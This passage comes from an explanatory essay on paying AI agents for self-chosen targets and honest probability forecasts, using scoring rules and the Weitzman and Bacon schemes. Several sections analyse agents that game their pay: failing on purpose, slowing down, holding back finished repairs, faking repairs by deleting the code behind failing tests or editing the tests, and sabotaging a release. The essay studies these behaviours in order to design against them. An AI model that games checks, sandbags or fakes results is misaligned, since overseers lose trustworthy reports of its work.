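The company could instead raise the fixed sum, so that the agent has more to lose. An extra 16 points is just enough. If the agent promises 68 and fixes 60, its pay is now zero, so the minimum no longer protects it from the penalty. The agent goes back to promising 68, but its average pay rises to 28 points, twice what it earned by exaggerating.

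A deposit is cheaper. If the vendor deposits 16 points and the company can keep them after a bad week, the agent again promises 68 and the vendor earns only 12 points on average. But the deposit needed depends on the worst possible week. Section 2's agent that sometimes gets stuck could promise 68 and fix nothing, so its vendor would need to deposit 196 points. Small vendors may be unable to tie up that much money.

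Jensen describes a method, which he credits to Bennett Stewart, for building up a deposit from earlier pay. The company pays out each bonus over about three years and keeps the balance in a "bonus bank" that earns interest. It deducts any later negative bonus from this bank. The minimum still matters for an agent that is new or has just had several bad weeks, because that agent has little in the bank.

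If the vendor can't risk any money, the company can raise α. With α at about 0.83 and the minimum still at zero, the agent promises 68 again and earns 17.3 points on average. This costs the company less than raising the fixed sum, but gives the agent less reason to be accurate. The agent would lose only 1.5 points on average by promising 80 instead of 68, a third of what it would lose with the original coefficients and no minimum.

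Jensen notes that limits on pay do little harm if they lie outside the range of likely results, but inside that range they can make a bad period worse. He recalls a manufacturer whose managers realised in November that they would miss their bonuses, and who then announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history. Because they had already missed that year's bonus, moving future expenses into the year didn't reduce their pay, and it made the next year's bonus easier to earn.

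### Jensen's objection to paying on targets

Jensen would remove targets from pay altogether, partly because they make forecasts unreliable. He also argues that managers who learn to lie in their budgets go on to mislead the board and investors. Managers also manipulate the actual results. At a heavy equipment maker in England, managers earned their bonuses by shipping unfinished machines to the Netherlands so that they could record the sales early. Finishing the machines in a warehouse near the customer was very expensive, and the company's profit fell.

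Jensen traces such behaviour to any jump or bend in the line that connects pay to results. In 2001 Chrysler paid its dealers nothing if they sold less than about 75% of a monthly target, $150 per car from there to just under the target, $250 per car from the target up to 110%, and $500 per car above that. By early April many dealers could see they would miss their targets, and they cut back their orders. Chrysler's sales fell 18% that month, far more than the industry's. He thinks it likely that dealers were also delaying April sales to reach the $500 rate in May.

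In Weitzman's scheme, the reward per repair also changes at the promised number. A repair earns the agent three points if it reduces a shortfall and half a point if it adds to a surplus. If the agent has a surplus this week and expects a shortfall next week, it can hold back a finished repair until Monday and gain 2.5 points without fixing anything more. That gain is γ − α, the same difference that penalizes inaccurate promises. With coefficients of 0.9, 1 and 1.4, the agent would gain only half a point by holding the repair back, but it would also have much less reason to promise accurately.

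The objection applies less well to how Weitzman's scheme sets the target. In Jensen's cases, superiors impose or negotiate targets, and managers gain by getting a low one. Under Weitzman's scheme, a manager who chooses a low target gives up pay. Jensen's largest estimate of the damage also comes from a different kind of rule, a piece rate with a cap. The sociologist Donald Roy worked in a machine shop for almost a year and secretly recorded how lathe operators responded to such a rule. He estimated that output would rise by between 33% and 150% if they stopped holding back. This is strong evidence against capping pay, but we can learn little from it about letting workers choose their targets.

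Jensen agrees that companies need budgets for coordination, but his straight-line pay doesn't reward accurate forecasts. A company may want to pay for accuracy when other people rely on the forecast, as in Weitzman's argument for planning. Neither Jensen nor Weitzman tested straight-line pay against self-chosen targets.

Targets may also make people work harder. Jensen quotes Edwin Locke's review of more than 500 studies of goal setting, about 90% of which found positive results. One survey in the review put the average improvement in real organisations at 16%. Jensen replies that laboratory studies are too short, and their stakes too small, for people to discover all the ways to cheat. He admits that there wasn't yet good statistical evidence on whether the benefits of targets outweigh the harm.

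The bend in the pay schedule at the promised amount is more dangerous when the agent can easily move results from one week to another. If the software company runs its tests every time the agent changes the code, it will notice a finished repair that the agent is holding back. The bend is then less dangerous than it would be with a sales manager who decides when to record a sale.

### Self-chosen targets compared with simpler contracts

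Holmstrom (1982), in *Design of incentive schemes and the new Soviet Incentive model*, considered whether the Soviet procedure improves on a fixed target. Freixas and colleagues, citing the 1979 working paper, report that he found it generally better to let the firm revise its target. The scheme can be seen as a menu from which the agent picks a target and the pay that goes with it, much as some regulators now offer utilities a menu of contracts. A fixed target is a menu with one item. A well-designed longer menu can't leave the principal worse off, and will leave it better off if the agent's choice reflects something the principal doesn't know. Holmstrom's result assumes that the planner commits in advance to how it will revise the scheme, an assumption Freixas and colleagues consider unrealistic.

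Their own comparison is less favourable to self-chosen targets. They state without proof that, in a one-period model with only two levels of productivity, the best fixed-target scheme and the best self-chosen-target scheme do equally well. Both do better than straight-line pay. With more than two levels, fixed and self-chosen targets no longer do equally well. The planner in their model also has no use for early information, because every unit has the same value whether or not anyone expected it. They acknowledge that an announcement could matter in other settings, for instance by giving the planner time to find another supplier.

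Hildebrandt considered where early information would justify the extra complexity. US defence and space contracts of the time already paid contractors for performance and made them bear part of the cost. They didn't pay for a forecast, although the government had to train maintenance crews before it knew how well the equipment would perform. He proposed adding a performance target chosen by the contractor. The contractor would bear a fixed share of the development costs and the same share of the later costs that its target and actual performance caused the government. A contractor that maximised its profit would also minimise the government's total expected cost. If those later costs change linearly on either side of the target, the contract has the same form as Weitzman's scheme.

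He recommended this only for purchases where a single supplier has a reason to understate its target and the government has to prepare before delivery. The software company is in a similar position if only one vendor's agent knows the code well enough to estimate the work and the company has to book testers by Monday. If it could wait until Friday and assign testers to whatever repairs had arrived, it could pay per repair and would not have to choose α and γ.

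## Paying for promises that are simply kept or broken

Weitzman's scheme charges the agent for each missing unit, but some jobs have no units to count. If the software company asks an AI agent to move its customer records to a new database by Friday, the new database will either pass the company's tests or fail them, and a partial move is useless. The agent can still promise too much or too little, because it can choose a harder or an easier job.

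### Choosing the size of the job

Suppose the company lets the agent pick one job from a long list. Each job has a size, s, between 0 and 100, which is its value in points if the agent completes it. Larger jobs fail more often. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the chance of success be

p(s) = 1 − s/100

A job of size 20 then succeeds 80% of the time, and a job of size 70 only 30% of the time.

If the company pays s points for success and nothing for failure, the agent earns s(1 − s/100) on average. This is highest at s = 50, where the agent averages 25 points and breaks half its promises. That may be what the company wants. If a failure costs it nothing beyond the job itself, its own average gain is also highest at 50. But if other people have planned around the job, a failure does damage, and the company can deduct k points per unit of size when it happens. The agent's average pay becomes

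s[p − k(1 − p)] = s[1 − (1 + k)s/100]

which is highest at s = 50/(1 + k).

| Deduction, k | Size chosen | Promises kept | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 80% | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 90% | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 95% | 2.5 |

The company can set k the same way it set γ, based on the damage a broken promise does. With the earlier figures of $100 for a promised repair and $150 for the rework when the repair is missing, k is 1.5 and the agent chooses a job of size 20.

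In Weitzman's scheme, the coefficients determine how reliable a promise is, whatever the spread of possible results. When a promise is simply kept or broken, its reliability also depends on how quickly jobs get harder as they get larger. For example, if the chance of completing a job of size s were 1 − (s/100)², so that medium-sized jobs were fairly safe, an agent facing a k of 4 would choose a job of size 26 and complete it 93% of the time.

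The deduction does guarantee a minimum chance of success. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, describe a quiz from work by Kalai and others in which a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A player gains on average by answering only if its chance of being right is above t. When t is 80%, a wrong answer loses 4 points. An agent facing a k of 4 therefore never gains on average from a job with less than an 80% chance of success. It chooses a job with a 90% chance because its average pay at exactly 80% is zero.

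### Why the company might want the odds

With a k of 4, the company gets reliable promises but very small jobs. It could plan around a larger, riskier job if it knew the odds. Suppose a failure does damage only when testers and other agents have relied on the job, and a success that nobody relied on is still worth 0.3 points per unit of size. If the company knows that a job of size 50 has only an even chance of success, it can treat the job as a possible bonus and gain 0.3 × 50 × 0.5 = 7.5 points on average, compared with 5 points from a job of size 10 that it relies on.

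The company could therefore ask the agent to state a probability of success, q, along with its choice of job. None of the payments above depends on q, so the agent loses nothing by stating it carelessly. To get an honest q, the company needs a proper scoring rule.

### Why the Brier score fails on its own

The Brier score seems an obvious candidate. With x as 1 for a kept promise and 0 for a broken one, it is

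−(x − q)²

This payment rule works well for grading forecasts on a fixed set of tasks, as in *MarketBench*, but it works badly as the only pay for an agent that chooses its own job and how much effort to put in.

An honest agent's average score is −p(1 − p). This is −0.25 for a job of size 50, the worst possible average, and −0.16 for a job of size 20 or 80. The agent can get a perfect score of zero by choosing a job so easy that it can't fail and stating 100%, or one so hard that it can't succeed and stating 0%. Both statements are honest, but neither job is useful to the company.

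Human forecasters face a similar temptation when they can choose their questions. *Scoring Rules*, a page on the Alignment Forum, warns that grading people by their average Brier score, which measures squared error, encourages them to answer only questions they know more about than usual. For example, a forecaster with an average score of 0.16 can expect to lower it only by answering questions where they are more than 80% sure of the answer.

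The score can also reward deliberate failure. Suppose the agent takes a job of size 70 and honestly states a 30% chance of finishing it. On Wednesday it finds that the job is easier than expected. Finishing would now score −0.49 and leaving it unfinished −0.09, so the agent gains 0.4 by stopping. In general, success scores 2q − 1 more than failure, where q is the stated chance of success, so the agent does better by failing whenever q is below one half.

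An agent that plans ahead can exploit this with any job. If it has a 70% chance of succeeding, it scores −0.21 on average when it states that chance and tries, but zero when it states 0% and fails on purpose. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that language models trained only for calibration may learn to do this. The models that Tan and colleagues trained on the Brier score alone gave almost no correct answers by the end of training.

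Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) raised the same worry about prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. If a company runs a market on whether it will release a product on time, an employee who has bet on a delay has a reason to sabotage the release.

### Adding a reward for success

The company can remove the incentive to fail by adding one point for success:

x − (x − q)²

Because x is either 0 or 1, x² equals x, and the expression simplifies to

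2qx − q²

A success therefore pays the agent 2q − q², and a failure costs it q². The difference is 2q, which is never negative, so the agent can't gain by failing once it has stated q.

The average pay is 2pq − q², or p² − (q − p)². The agent therefore earns the most by honestly stating q = p, which pays p² on average. Misstating the probability by 10 percentage points lowers its average pay by 0.01. Since p² rises with p, the agent also can't gain by planning to fail and stating a low q. Damani and colleagues proposed this reward for training language models that answer a question and state their confidence, and they proved both properties. Tan and colleagues trace the idea of paying for correctness alongside a proper scoring rule to a 1966 paper by Shuford and others.

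Building the combined score from small bets, a method that Tan and colleagues use, also shows why it works. For every probability t between 0 and 1, the company offers the agent a tiny bet that wins 2(1 − t) if the job succeeds and loses 2t if it fails. The bet is worth 2(p − t) on average, so the agent should accept it only if its chance of success, p, is above t. Stating q means accepting every bet with t up to q. Together, those bets win 2q − q² after a success and lose q² after a failure, as in the combined score. An agent that overstates its chance accepts some bad bets, and one that understates it turns down some good ones. Since all the bets are on success, the agent never gains by failing.

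The reward for success has to be large enough that the agent still attempts hard jobs. If the company adds only half a point for success, an honest agent with a chance p of succeeding averages p(p − 0.5) points, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. It then does better to give up and state 0%. In one of Tan and colleagues' training experiments, a model rewarded in these proportions lost accuracy mainly on the harder questions.

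With a logarithmic scoring rule, no fixed reward for success is large enough to ensure that success always pays more than failure. This rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened. If the agent states a 1% chance of success, failure pays about 4.6 points more than success before the reward is added, and if it states 0.1%, about 6.9 more. Damani and colleagues show that this gap grows without limit as the stated chance approaches zero. A company can still use the rule if it limits the answers it accepts. If it accepts only values between about 0.5% and 99.5%, a reward of 5.3 points for success covers the gap.

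The combined score has one weakness, which is that success and failure both score zero when q is zero, so an agent that has stated 0% gains nothing by succeeding. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) argues that this may make training depend too much on which examples the model happens to see. One of its remedies is to cut the Brier term to a third of its original weight, so that success always scores at least two thirds of a point and failure never scores above zero. The honest q is still the best one to state, because the term that rewards success doesn't depend on q.

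### Scaling the score by size

The combined score still leads the agent to choose trivial jobs. An honest agent with probability p of success earns p² on average, and p is highest for a job of size zero. Damani and colleagues didn't need to address this because their models answered the questions they were given, whereas an agent that bids for jobs can look for easy ones.

The company should therefore multiply the whole score by the size of the job:

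s(2qx − q²)

The agent's average pay, if it is honest, becomes

s × p² = s(1 − s/100)²

The derivative is (1 − s/100)(1 − 3s/100), which is zero at s = 33⅓. The agent chooses a job of size 33 and states a probability of about 67%. It receives 29.6 points if it succeeds and loses 14.8 if it fails, so it gains 14.8 on average.

This agent is more cautious than one paid only for success, which chose 50, because p² falls faster than p as jobs get harder. Under the combined score, a job with a 50% chance of success earns only a quarter of a point per unit of size.

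### The general form

Many other payments have the same properties. They all take the form

s[G(q) + G′(q)(x − q)]

where G is a convex function, meaning that its graph never bends downward, and G′ is its slope. Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, use a theorem of Savage's that gives this form for any differentiable payment that elicits an honest average. They also allow an extra reward that depends only on the result. With a pass/fail job, such a reward is a straight line in p, so it can be part of G.

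If the true chance is p, the average payment is s[G(q) + G′(q)(p − q)]. The expression in brackets is the height at p of the tangent line to G at q. A convex curve never goes below its tangent lines, so the agent can't average more than s × G(p), which it gets by stating p.

Success pays s × G′(q) more than failure, so the company also needs G to be increasing. The Brier score alone corresponds to G(p) = p² − p, which falls until p reaches one half, and that is why the agent could gain by failing. The combined score corresponds to G(p) = p², which keeps rising because its slope is 2p. The requirement that G increase is the pass/fail case of a more general test for manipulation.

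Paying for success and deducting k for failure also fits the form, with G(p) = p − k(1 − p). This is a straight line, so its tangent is the same at every point and every q earns the same.

### Adding a small term to the company's own gains and losses

A company that already has the right reward and deduction can get an honest q by adding a small share of a strictly proper scoring rule, under which only the honest answer has the highest expected payment. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) notes that even a tiny share makes honesty strictly best where it was previously only tied with other answers.

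Suppose a success is worth s to the company and a failure costs it 4s. It pays the agent those amounts plus a tenth of the combined score:

s[x − 4(1 − x)] + 0.1s(2qx − q²)

An honest agent now earns s[p − 4(1 − p) + 0.1p²] on average and chooses a job of size 10.6 instead of 10. Before paying the agent, the company gains an average of 4.98 points from this job, compared with 5 from the ideal one. The loss is small because the company's average gain changes little near its maximum.

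*Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) proves a related result for people who predict their own behaviour. In one example, a worker declares in advance how likely she is to take a photograph by day rather than at night. She prefers the day if it is sunny and the night if it rains, and has no preference if it is cloudy. Without a score, she might toss a coin on cloudy days, making the overall chance of a daytime photograph 80%. With a proper score added to her own gains, she does better to always choose the day when it is cloudy and declare 90%, because more predictable behaviour earns a higher score. The score therefore changes her behaviour as well as her prediction, but it never leads her to give up more of her own gains than the maximum score.

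A very small term, like a small gap between γ and α, gives the agent little reason to be accurate. With a weight of 0.1, an agent that overstates q by ten percentage points loses about a hundredth of a point. Suppose looking capable is worth 0.002 points to the agent for each percentage point it adds to q. The table shows the result for three weights on the combined score.

| Weight | Size chosen | Company's average gain | Overstatement of q |
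|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.6 | 4.98 | 9 percentage points |
| 0.3 | 11.7 | 4.85 | 3 percentage points |
| 1 | 14.8 | 3.87 | 0.7 percentage points |

A weight of 0.3 looks like a good compromise, since it removes most of the exaggeration and reduces the company's gain by only 3%.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) analyses experts who care what the principal does with their forecasts. When the principal doesn't know exactly what an expert wants, more curvature in the expert's total payment limits both how much the expert can gain by misreporting and how far they will misreport. Boutilier also shows that the principal needs strong curvature only near the probabilities at which its decision would change. If the software company relies on a job only when q is above 85%, it can concentrate the curvature around 85% and tolerate some exaggeration elsewhere.

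### Why honest odds don't determine ambition

Honesty requires G to be convex, but that doesn't determine its height or slope, so the company still has a wide choice of G. That choice affects which job the agent takes. A job one unit larger adds G(p) to the agent's average pay, but lowers it by s × G′(p)/100 because the chance of success falls by one percentage point. The agent usually does best where the gain equals the loss.

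| G(p) | Size chosen | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| p² + 0.5 | 100 | 0% |
| p² + p | 42 | 58% |
| p² | 33 | 67% |
| p⁴ | 20 | 80% |
| p² − 0.5 | 14 | 86% |

All five payments make honesty the agent's best choice, and none of them rewards deliberate failure once the agent has taken a job. But depending on the payment, the agent may choose anything from a fairly safe job to an impossible one. In the top row, the company pays half a point per unit of size whatever happens, so the agent takes the largest job on the list, truthfully says that it has no chance, and collects 50 points. In the bottom row, the company charges half a point per unit of size, and the agent becomes cautious. Adding or subtracting the half point doesn't change the best q for a given job, so a company that checked only whether the agent's probabilities were accurate would not notice the difference.

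The payments also differ in how much they reward the agent for investigating a job before it states q. Suppose a job seems to have a 50% chance of success, and a test would show whether the true chance is 20% or 80%. The test raises the agent's average pay by 0.09 points per unit of size under p², and by 0.14 under p⁴. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) studies this difference with a forecaster who can pay to toss a coin repeatedly before estimating how often it lands heads. Every proper rule leads the forecaster to report the resulting belief honestly, but some make it worthwhile to toss the coin many more times. Li and colleagues find that when scores must stay within a fixed range, the quadratic rule can be far from the best at rewarding such effort, but it does reasonably well when the principal doesn't know what the forecaster initially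 believed.

The company can set G to what a job is worth to it at each chance of success. Boutilier points out that this value is convex if the company makes the best decision for each forecast. In the example with a k of 4, the company gains 5p − 4 points per unit of size if it relies on the job and 0.3p if it treats the job as a bonus, so it should rely on the job only when p is above 85%. If it pays the agent whatever it actually gains after making that decision, the agent chooses the job of size 50, which earns 7.5 points on average, over the job of size 10, which the company would rely on and which earns 5. If a success the company hadn't relied on were worth only 0.1 points per unit, the larger job would earn 2.5 points on average, and the agent would choose the smaller one.

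This payment has straight sections, so the agent could state any probability below 85% for the larger job without affecting its pay. Adding a tenth of the combined score makes the honest answer strictly best. With this addition, when an unexpected success is worth 0.3 points per unit, the agent chooses a job of size 46 and states a 54% chance of success. The company's average gain falls only from 7.5 points to 7.46.

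## Checking whether the agent gains by slowing down, playing safe or faking results

Even when a payment rule rewards honesty, an agent may be able to earn more by doing worse work. The Brier score on its own had this flaw, because it could reward an agent for failing on purpose. A company can check any payment rule for this flaw in advance by working out what the agent would earn for every possible result, for each promise it might make. The rule doesn't have the flaw if a better result never earns the agent less, whichever promise it has made.

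A rule that pays only for accuracy fails this test. Suppose the software company pays 100 points a week and deducts one point for each repair above or below the promised number. The agent knows it can fix at least 60 faults a week, so it promises 60, stops there and collects the full 100 points every week. The company gets perfect forecasts but loses an average of 20 repairs a week. If the promise were a completion date, the agent would pad its estimate and then slow down to match it.

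### Rewarding speed and accuracy together

Bacon and colleagues studied the problem in software development, where the result, y, is the time a task takes, so a lower result is better. Their model has a worker, who does the task, and a manager, who tells the company when to expect it. Both may know something the company doesn't about how long the task would take at full speed. The worker first tells the manager as much as he chooses. The manager then predicts the completion time, ŷ. Finally, the worker does the task, at full speed or more slowly, and the company pays both according to the prediction and the actual time. The worker can't go past a known latest date, because everyone would then see that he was dawdling.

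The goal is to find payments under which the worker shares everything he knows, the manager predicts the average time the task would take at full speed, the worker works at full speed, and the two of them can't earn more in total by colluding. The model assumes that salaries and promotions compensate the worker for the strain of working fast, so the payments only have to ensure that he never earns more by working slower.

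Paying the two people for different things doesn't achieve this. Suppose the company pays the worker 2ŷ − y, so that he earns a point for every day he saves, and pays the manager a fixed amount minus the squared error of her prediction. Each day added to her prediction earns the worker two points, so he hides any information that would shorten it. The two can also agree to delay the task. If the task would take four days and the latest date is day ten, an accurate prediction earns the worker 8 − 4 = 4 points. If the manager predicts ten days and the worker takes all ten, he earns 20 − 10 = 10 points, and her prediction is still perfect.

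The worker therefore needs a stake in accuracy too. Bacon and colleagues show that both payments must take the form

f(y) + G(ŷ) + G′(ŷ)(y − ŷ)

where f depends only on the actual time and the rest is Savage's form again, with a convex G whose slope is G′. One more day changes the payment by f′(y) + G′(ŷ), so the company also needs

f′(y) + G′(ŷ) ≤ 0

for every possible time and prediction. This has to hold for the worker's payment and for the two payments added together. The manager's own payment may rise with a delay as long as the worker loses at least as much, since otherwise they could share the gain. The company can construct such a payment by choosing a convex G and then deducting, for each day the task takes, at least as much as the steepest slope of G.

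For tasks that take at most ten days, one payment of this kind is

(10 − y)² − (y − ŷ)²

which rewards early completion and deducts the squared error. A worker who is ready after four days when the manager has predicted six earns 36 − 4 = 32 points. Waiting until day six would remove the error but leave him with only 16. If the company had deducted the squared error and paid nothing for speed, waiting would have gained him four points.

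The model assumes that a worker can pretend a finished task is unfinished but can't pass off an unfinished task as finished. Without that assumption, the payment above is useless, because the pair could predict that the task will take almost no time, report it as done straight away and collect nearly 100 points each. For an AI agent, the assumption holds only to the extent that the tests for completion reject unfinished work.

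The research grew out of a scheme at IBM. From 2009, the company used "Blue Sheets" to record managers' predictions and the actual completion times of internal software tasks. It scored workers and managers on these records and gave the top scorers recognition. The scoring system had none of the four properties. Bacon and colleagues saw some signs of collusion in the data, but drew no strong conclusion because much of the information was self-reported. They were planning to test a new scoring system against the old one.

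### Splitting one promise into several

An agent that can decide how many predictions to make may split a task just to collect more payments. Bacon and colleagues first require that no score be negative, because otherwise a worker with a stream of tasks can gain by being slow. If finishing a task in one hour scores −1 and finishing it in ten scores −2, the worker is better off taking ten hours, because finishing early would leave him nine hours for other tasks that also bring negative scores.

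But in the family of payments they examine, if no score is negative and the worker never gains by delaying, a worker with a two-part task always earns more by predicting each part separately, even when the time the first part takes is no guide to the second. The company then pays twice for a forecast that is no better. Their solution is to allow negative scores on the parts and add a large bonus when the whole task is complete. This works only if the company can tell a whole task from part of one.

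Splitting is useful when the first part does tell the worker something about the second. Suppose each part takes two or four days with equal probability. With probability r, the second part takes as long as the first, and otherwise its length is independent. Each prediction earns

C − ky + 2yŷ − ŷ²

where C is a flat payment and k is large enough to make delay costly. Their calculation implies that splitting changes the worker's average pay by C − 18 + r². With C at 17.5, he splits the task only if r is at least 0.71. At 18 he splits every task, and below 17 he splits none, so a company that wants splitting only where it helps has to set C carefully.

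In simulations of a three-part task, the worker's best strategy was to make two predictions when the lengths of the parts were only weakly related. When the lengths were more closely related, the worker did better to predict the first part alone, then predict the other two separately if the first went slowly, or together if it went quickly.

They found no satisfactory way to let the worker revise a prediction as the task progresses. If the company averages the scores of all his predictions, he can submit many more just before he finishes, when he is almost certain of the answer. If it accepts predictions only at fixed intervals, he may slow down to fit in another. If it weights each prediction by how long it stood, he gains by lingering over the parts he can predict well. An AI agent could exploit the first weakness with almost no effort. The software company can still ask its agent for an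 update on Wednesday, but it should base the pay on Monday's promise.

### Several forecasters of the same result

A company might ask several agents, including some that can influence whether a release succeeds, about that release. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi and colleagues call a payment method principal-aligned if it never gives an agent a reason to act against the principal's interests, and they identify all the proper scoring rules with this property. Their work concerns probabilities for a list of possible outcomes. Bacon and colleagues note that it can be extended to averages, which would give their own conditions on pay.

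Shi and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a principal-aligned method for n agents requires payments on the order of n times those of a method that ignores alignment. A similar result holds when the principal's interests are uncertain or the agents can take only certain actions.

Prediction markets can be cheap because they pay each new forecaster only for improving on the last forecast, but this rule can give an agent a reason to sabotage the work. Suppose the company applies it to the combined score for pass/fail jobs, 2qx − q², where q is the stated chance of success and x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. One agent says the release has an 80% chance of success, and a second lowers this to 60%. The second agent receives the score for 60% minus the score for 80%, which is −0.12 points if the release succeeds and 0.28 if it fails, so it has a reason to sabotage the release. If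 the company pays each agent the full combined score, no agent has such a reason, but the bill grows with the number of agents.

The company can't avoid this cost by shrinking all the payments, because the agents would then have little reason to find out anything. Shi and colleagues correct their measure of this incentive in an erratum. A scoring rule provides incentive c if, for any fixed answer the agent might give without thinking, the truth would pay at least c more in some circumstances. A company with a limited budget could pay the full score to the agents that work on the release and let outsiders, who can't affect the release, compete in a cheaper market.

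### Working before and after the promise

The Weitzman scheme passes the basic test because a better result always earns the agent more. With coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 3, each extra repair earns three points until the agent reaches the promised number, and half a point after that. But the test leaves out the effort a repair takes, and the agent may still stop early if saving that effort is worth more to it than half a point.

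The timing of the work matters. Suppose the agent can build a better debugging tool on Monday that adds one repair to every possible result. If it builds the tool before making its promise, it can also raise the promise by one and earn β, or one point.

If it has already promised 68, the extra repair is worth three points in the 20% of weeks when it falls short and half a point in the other 80%, which also averages one point. The two amounts are equal because the agent's best promise is the one at which

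pα + (1 − p)γ = β

where p is the reliability. An agent that has promised too little has less reason to prepare. At a promise of 60, which it is sure to keep, the extra repair earns only half a point. At a promise of 80 it earns 1.75 points on average, so exaggeration makes the agent work harder, although at the price of more broken promises.

Suppose the agent decides as it goes along whether to continue, and each repair uses computing worth k points to it. If k is below α, the agent fixes every fault it can. If k is above γ, fixing a fault isn't worthwhile even when it counts toward the promise. If k is between the two, the agent works until it meets its promise and then stops.

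Take a cost of 0.7 points. In a week when it could fix 90 faults, an agent that has promised 68 stops at 68, because each further repair would earn 0.5 and cost 0.7. An agent that expects to stop there will also promise less. By promising one more repair that it turns out to be able to make, it gains β − k, or 0.3 points, instead of β − α. The cost k therefore replaces α in the formula for reliability, which becomes

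(γ − β)/(γ − k) = 2/2.3

or about 87%. The agent promises 65 repairs and almost always delivers exactly that number. The company receives about 65 repairs a week on average, although the agent could have made 80.

This can be reasonable, because if α matches what an unexpected repair is worth to the company, a repair that costs more than α isn't worth making. But a company that pays much less than its repairs are worth to save money will lose some repairs it would have wanted. It can check its records for this problem, which will make results bunch at exactly the promised number.

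The company could stop the bunching by raising α to 0.75, just above the cost, and lowering γ to 2. The best promise is then 68 again, with a reliability of 80%, and the agent keeps working after it reaches the promise. But γ − α falls from 2.5 to 1.25, which halves the penalty for misstating the promise.

In Weitzman's version of late effort, the enterprise produces its usual output at no extra cost and incurs a cost only when it makes up a shortfall. He saw this effort as useful because planners can rely more on a target if the enterprise will work to reach it.

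### When results are cheap to fake

Late effort changes the promise much more if each unit costs the agent less than β. Each additional unit it promises then earns one point, and it can always supply a missing unit for less. Suppose the agent can make extra repairs late on Friday for 0.8 points each, up to the 100 faults on the list. If it promises 100, it has to add 20 repairs on average, so it earns an average of 100 − 0.8 × 20 = 84 points, compared with 72 if it promises 68 and adds none. It will therefore promise 100 every week, however hard the faults look on Monday.

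If the added repairs are real, the company gets all 100 and has no reason to complain. But the formula pays the same for a repair that only looks real. An agent could delete the part of the program that triggers a failing test, or change the test itself. The company would then get 80 real repairs on average and 20 fakes, and it couldn't tell from the promise how much work to expect.

How much the agent fakes depends on what it loses with each fake, including any risk of punishment. The table keeps the coefficients at 0.5, 1 and 3 and assumes that the company counts every fake as a repair.

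| Cost of a fake | Promise | Average number of fakes | Promises that appear kept | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68 | 0 | 80% | 72 |
| 2 | 73 | 2.2 | 100% | 73.3 |
| 1.2 | 89 | 10.2 | 100% | 77.1 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 20 | 100% | 84 |

When a fake costs more than γ, the agent accepts the penalty for a shortfall instead of faking. When a fake costs between β and γ, the agent overpromises somewhat and covers its shortfalls with fakes. At β or below, it promises everything on the list. The company can't detect this faking by checking whether the agent keeps its promises. If an agent is paid for 80% reliability but never misses, and it promises more than before, its results are worth checking for fakes.

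A steeper penalty for shortfalls makes faking more attractive. With γ at 3, losing four points for faking is enough to deter the agent. With γ at 10, the agent saves six points each time it fakes a missing repair. A company that raises γ to get more reliable promises may therefore get more fakes instead.

Audits raise the cost of faking. Suppose a fake takes 0.1 points of computing to produce, and the company catches 30% of fakes and counts them as missing repairs. A fake then costs the agent 0.1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1 point on average. That isn't quite enough to stop it from promising all 100, because the cost has to exceed β. To make a fake cost more than γ, the company would have to add a fine of about 6.7 points for each one it catches. If it caught 90% of fakes, a fine of 0.3 points would be enough. Better tests are also more dependable than large fines, which may be impossible to collect if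 there is a limit on how far the agent's pay can fall.

### The preference for predictable work

An agent can also reduce its errors honestly, by choosing work whose outcome is easier to predict. Suppose the company lets the agent choose which part of the program to work on. In the usual part, every result from 60 to 100 repairs is equally likely. In an older, well-understood part, every result from 70 to 80 is equally likely. The older part averages 75 repairs, five fewer than the usual one.

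With coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 3, the agent promises 72 if it works on the older part. Its average pay there is 73, which is the 75 points it earns for repairs minus two for errors. In the usual part, it earns 80 points for repairs but loses eight for errors, which leaves 72. The agent therefore chooses the older part. It cares only about its average pay, not about risk itself, and it hasn't misled anyone. But the charge for errors lowers its average pay when results are uncertain.

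Whether this choice suits the company depends on what errors cost it. If the coefficients are in the same proportions as the earlier values ($100 for a promised repair, $30 for an unexpected one and $250 for a missing one), the company gets an average value of $7,261 a week from the older part and $7,045 from the usual one. Surprises take up so much of the testers' and the second AI agent's time that the company is better off with fewer but more predictable repairs. A company that sets its coefficients in proportion to its own gains and losses can leave the choice to the agent.

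Now suppose surprises matter little, with an unexpected repair worth $90 and a missing one costing $120. If the company keeps paying 0.5, 1 and 3, the agent still chooses the older part. The company then gains about $7,460 a week instead of $7,860, because it is paying for more predictability than it needs.

The company can correct this by increasing the pay per repair without changing the charges for errors. If it adds one point to each coefficient, making them 1.5, 2 and 4, the agent averages 152 points with the usual part and 148 with the older one, so it chooses the usual one. Alternatively, the company can reduce the gap between γ and α. With coefficients of 0.9, 1 and 1.4, the agent also prefers the usual part but has less reason to promise accurately.

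The same charge for errors gave the agent a reason to spend an hour reading the fault list before making a promise. Reading the list and choosing dull work both reduce the uncertainty remaining on Monday, and the Weitzman scheme rewards both in the same way. If the company wants careful preparation on difficult projects, it may therefore have to restrict which work the agent can choose.

### Contracts that reward only the average

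A company can avoid the preference for predictable work altogether by paying

B = G(ŷ) + G′(ŷ)(y − ŷ)

where G is convex and increasing. This is the form that elicited honest probabilities for pass/fail jobs, applied to an amount. Once the agent has made its promise, its pay is a straight line in the result, and that line is the tangent to G at the promised number.

For the same reason as with probabilities, the agent earns the most by promising its average result, m. Its average pay is then G(m), which depends on no other feature of the distribution. Because G is increasing, every line slopes upwards, so the rule never pays more for a worse result. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (Cai, Mahdian and colleagues, 2018) uses the pass/fail version in an auction where merchants state how likely customers are to buy their coupons.

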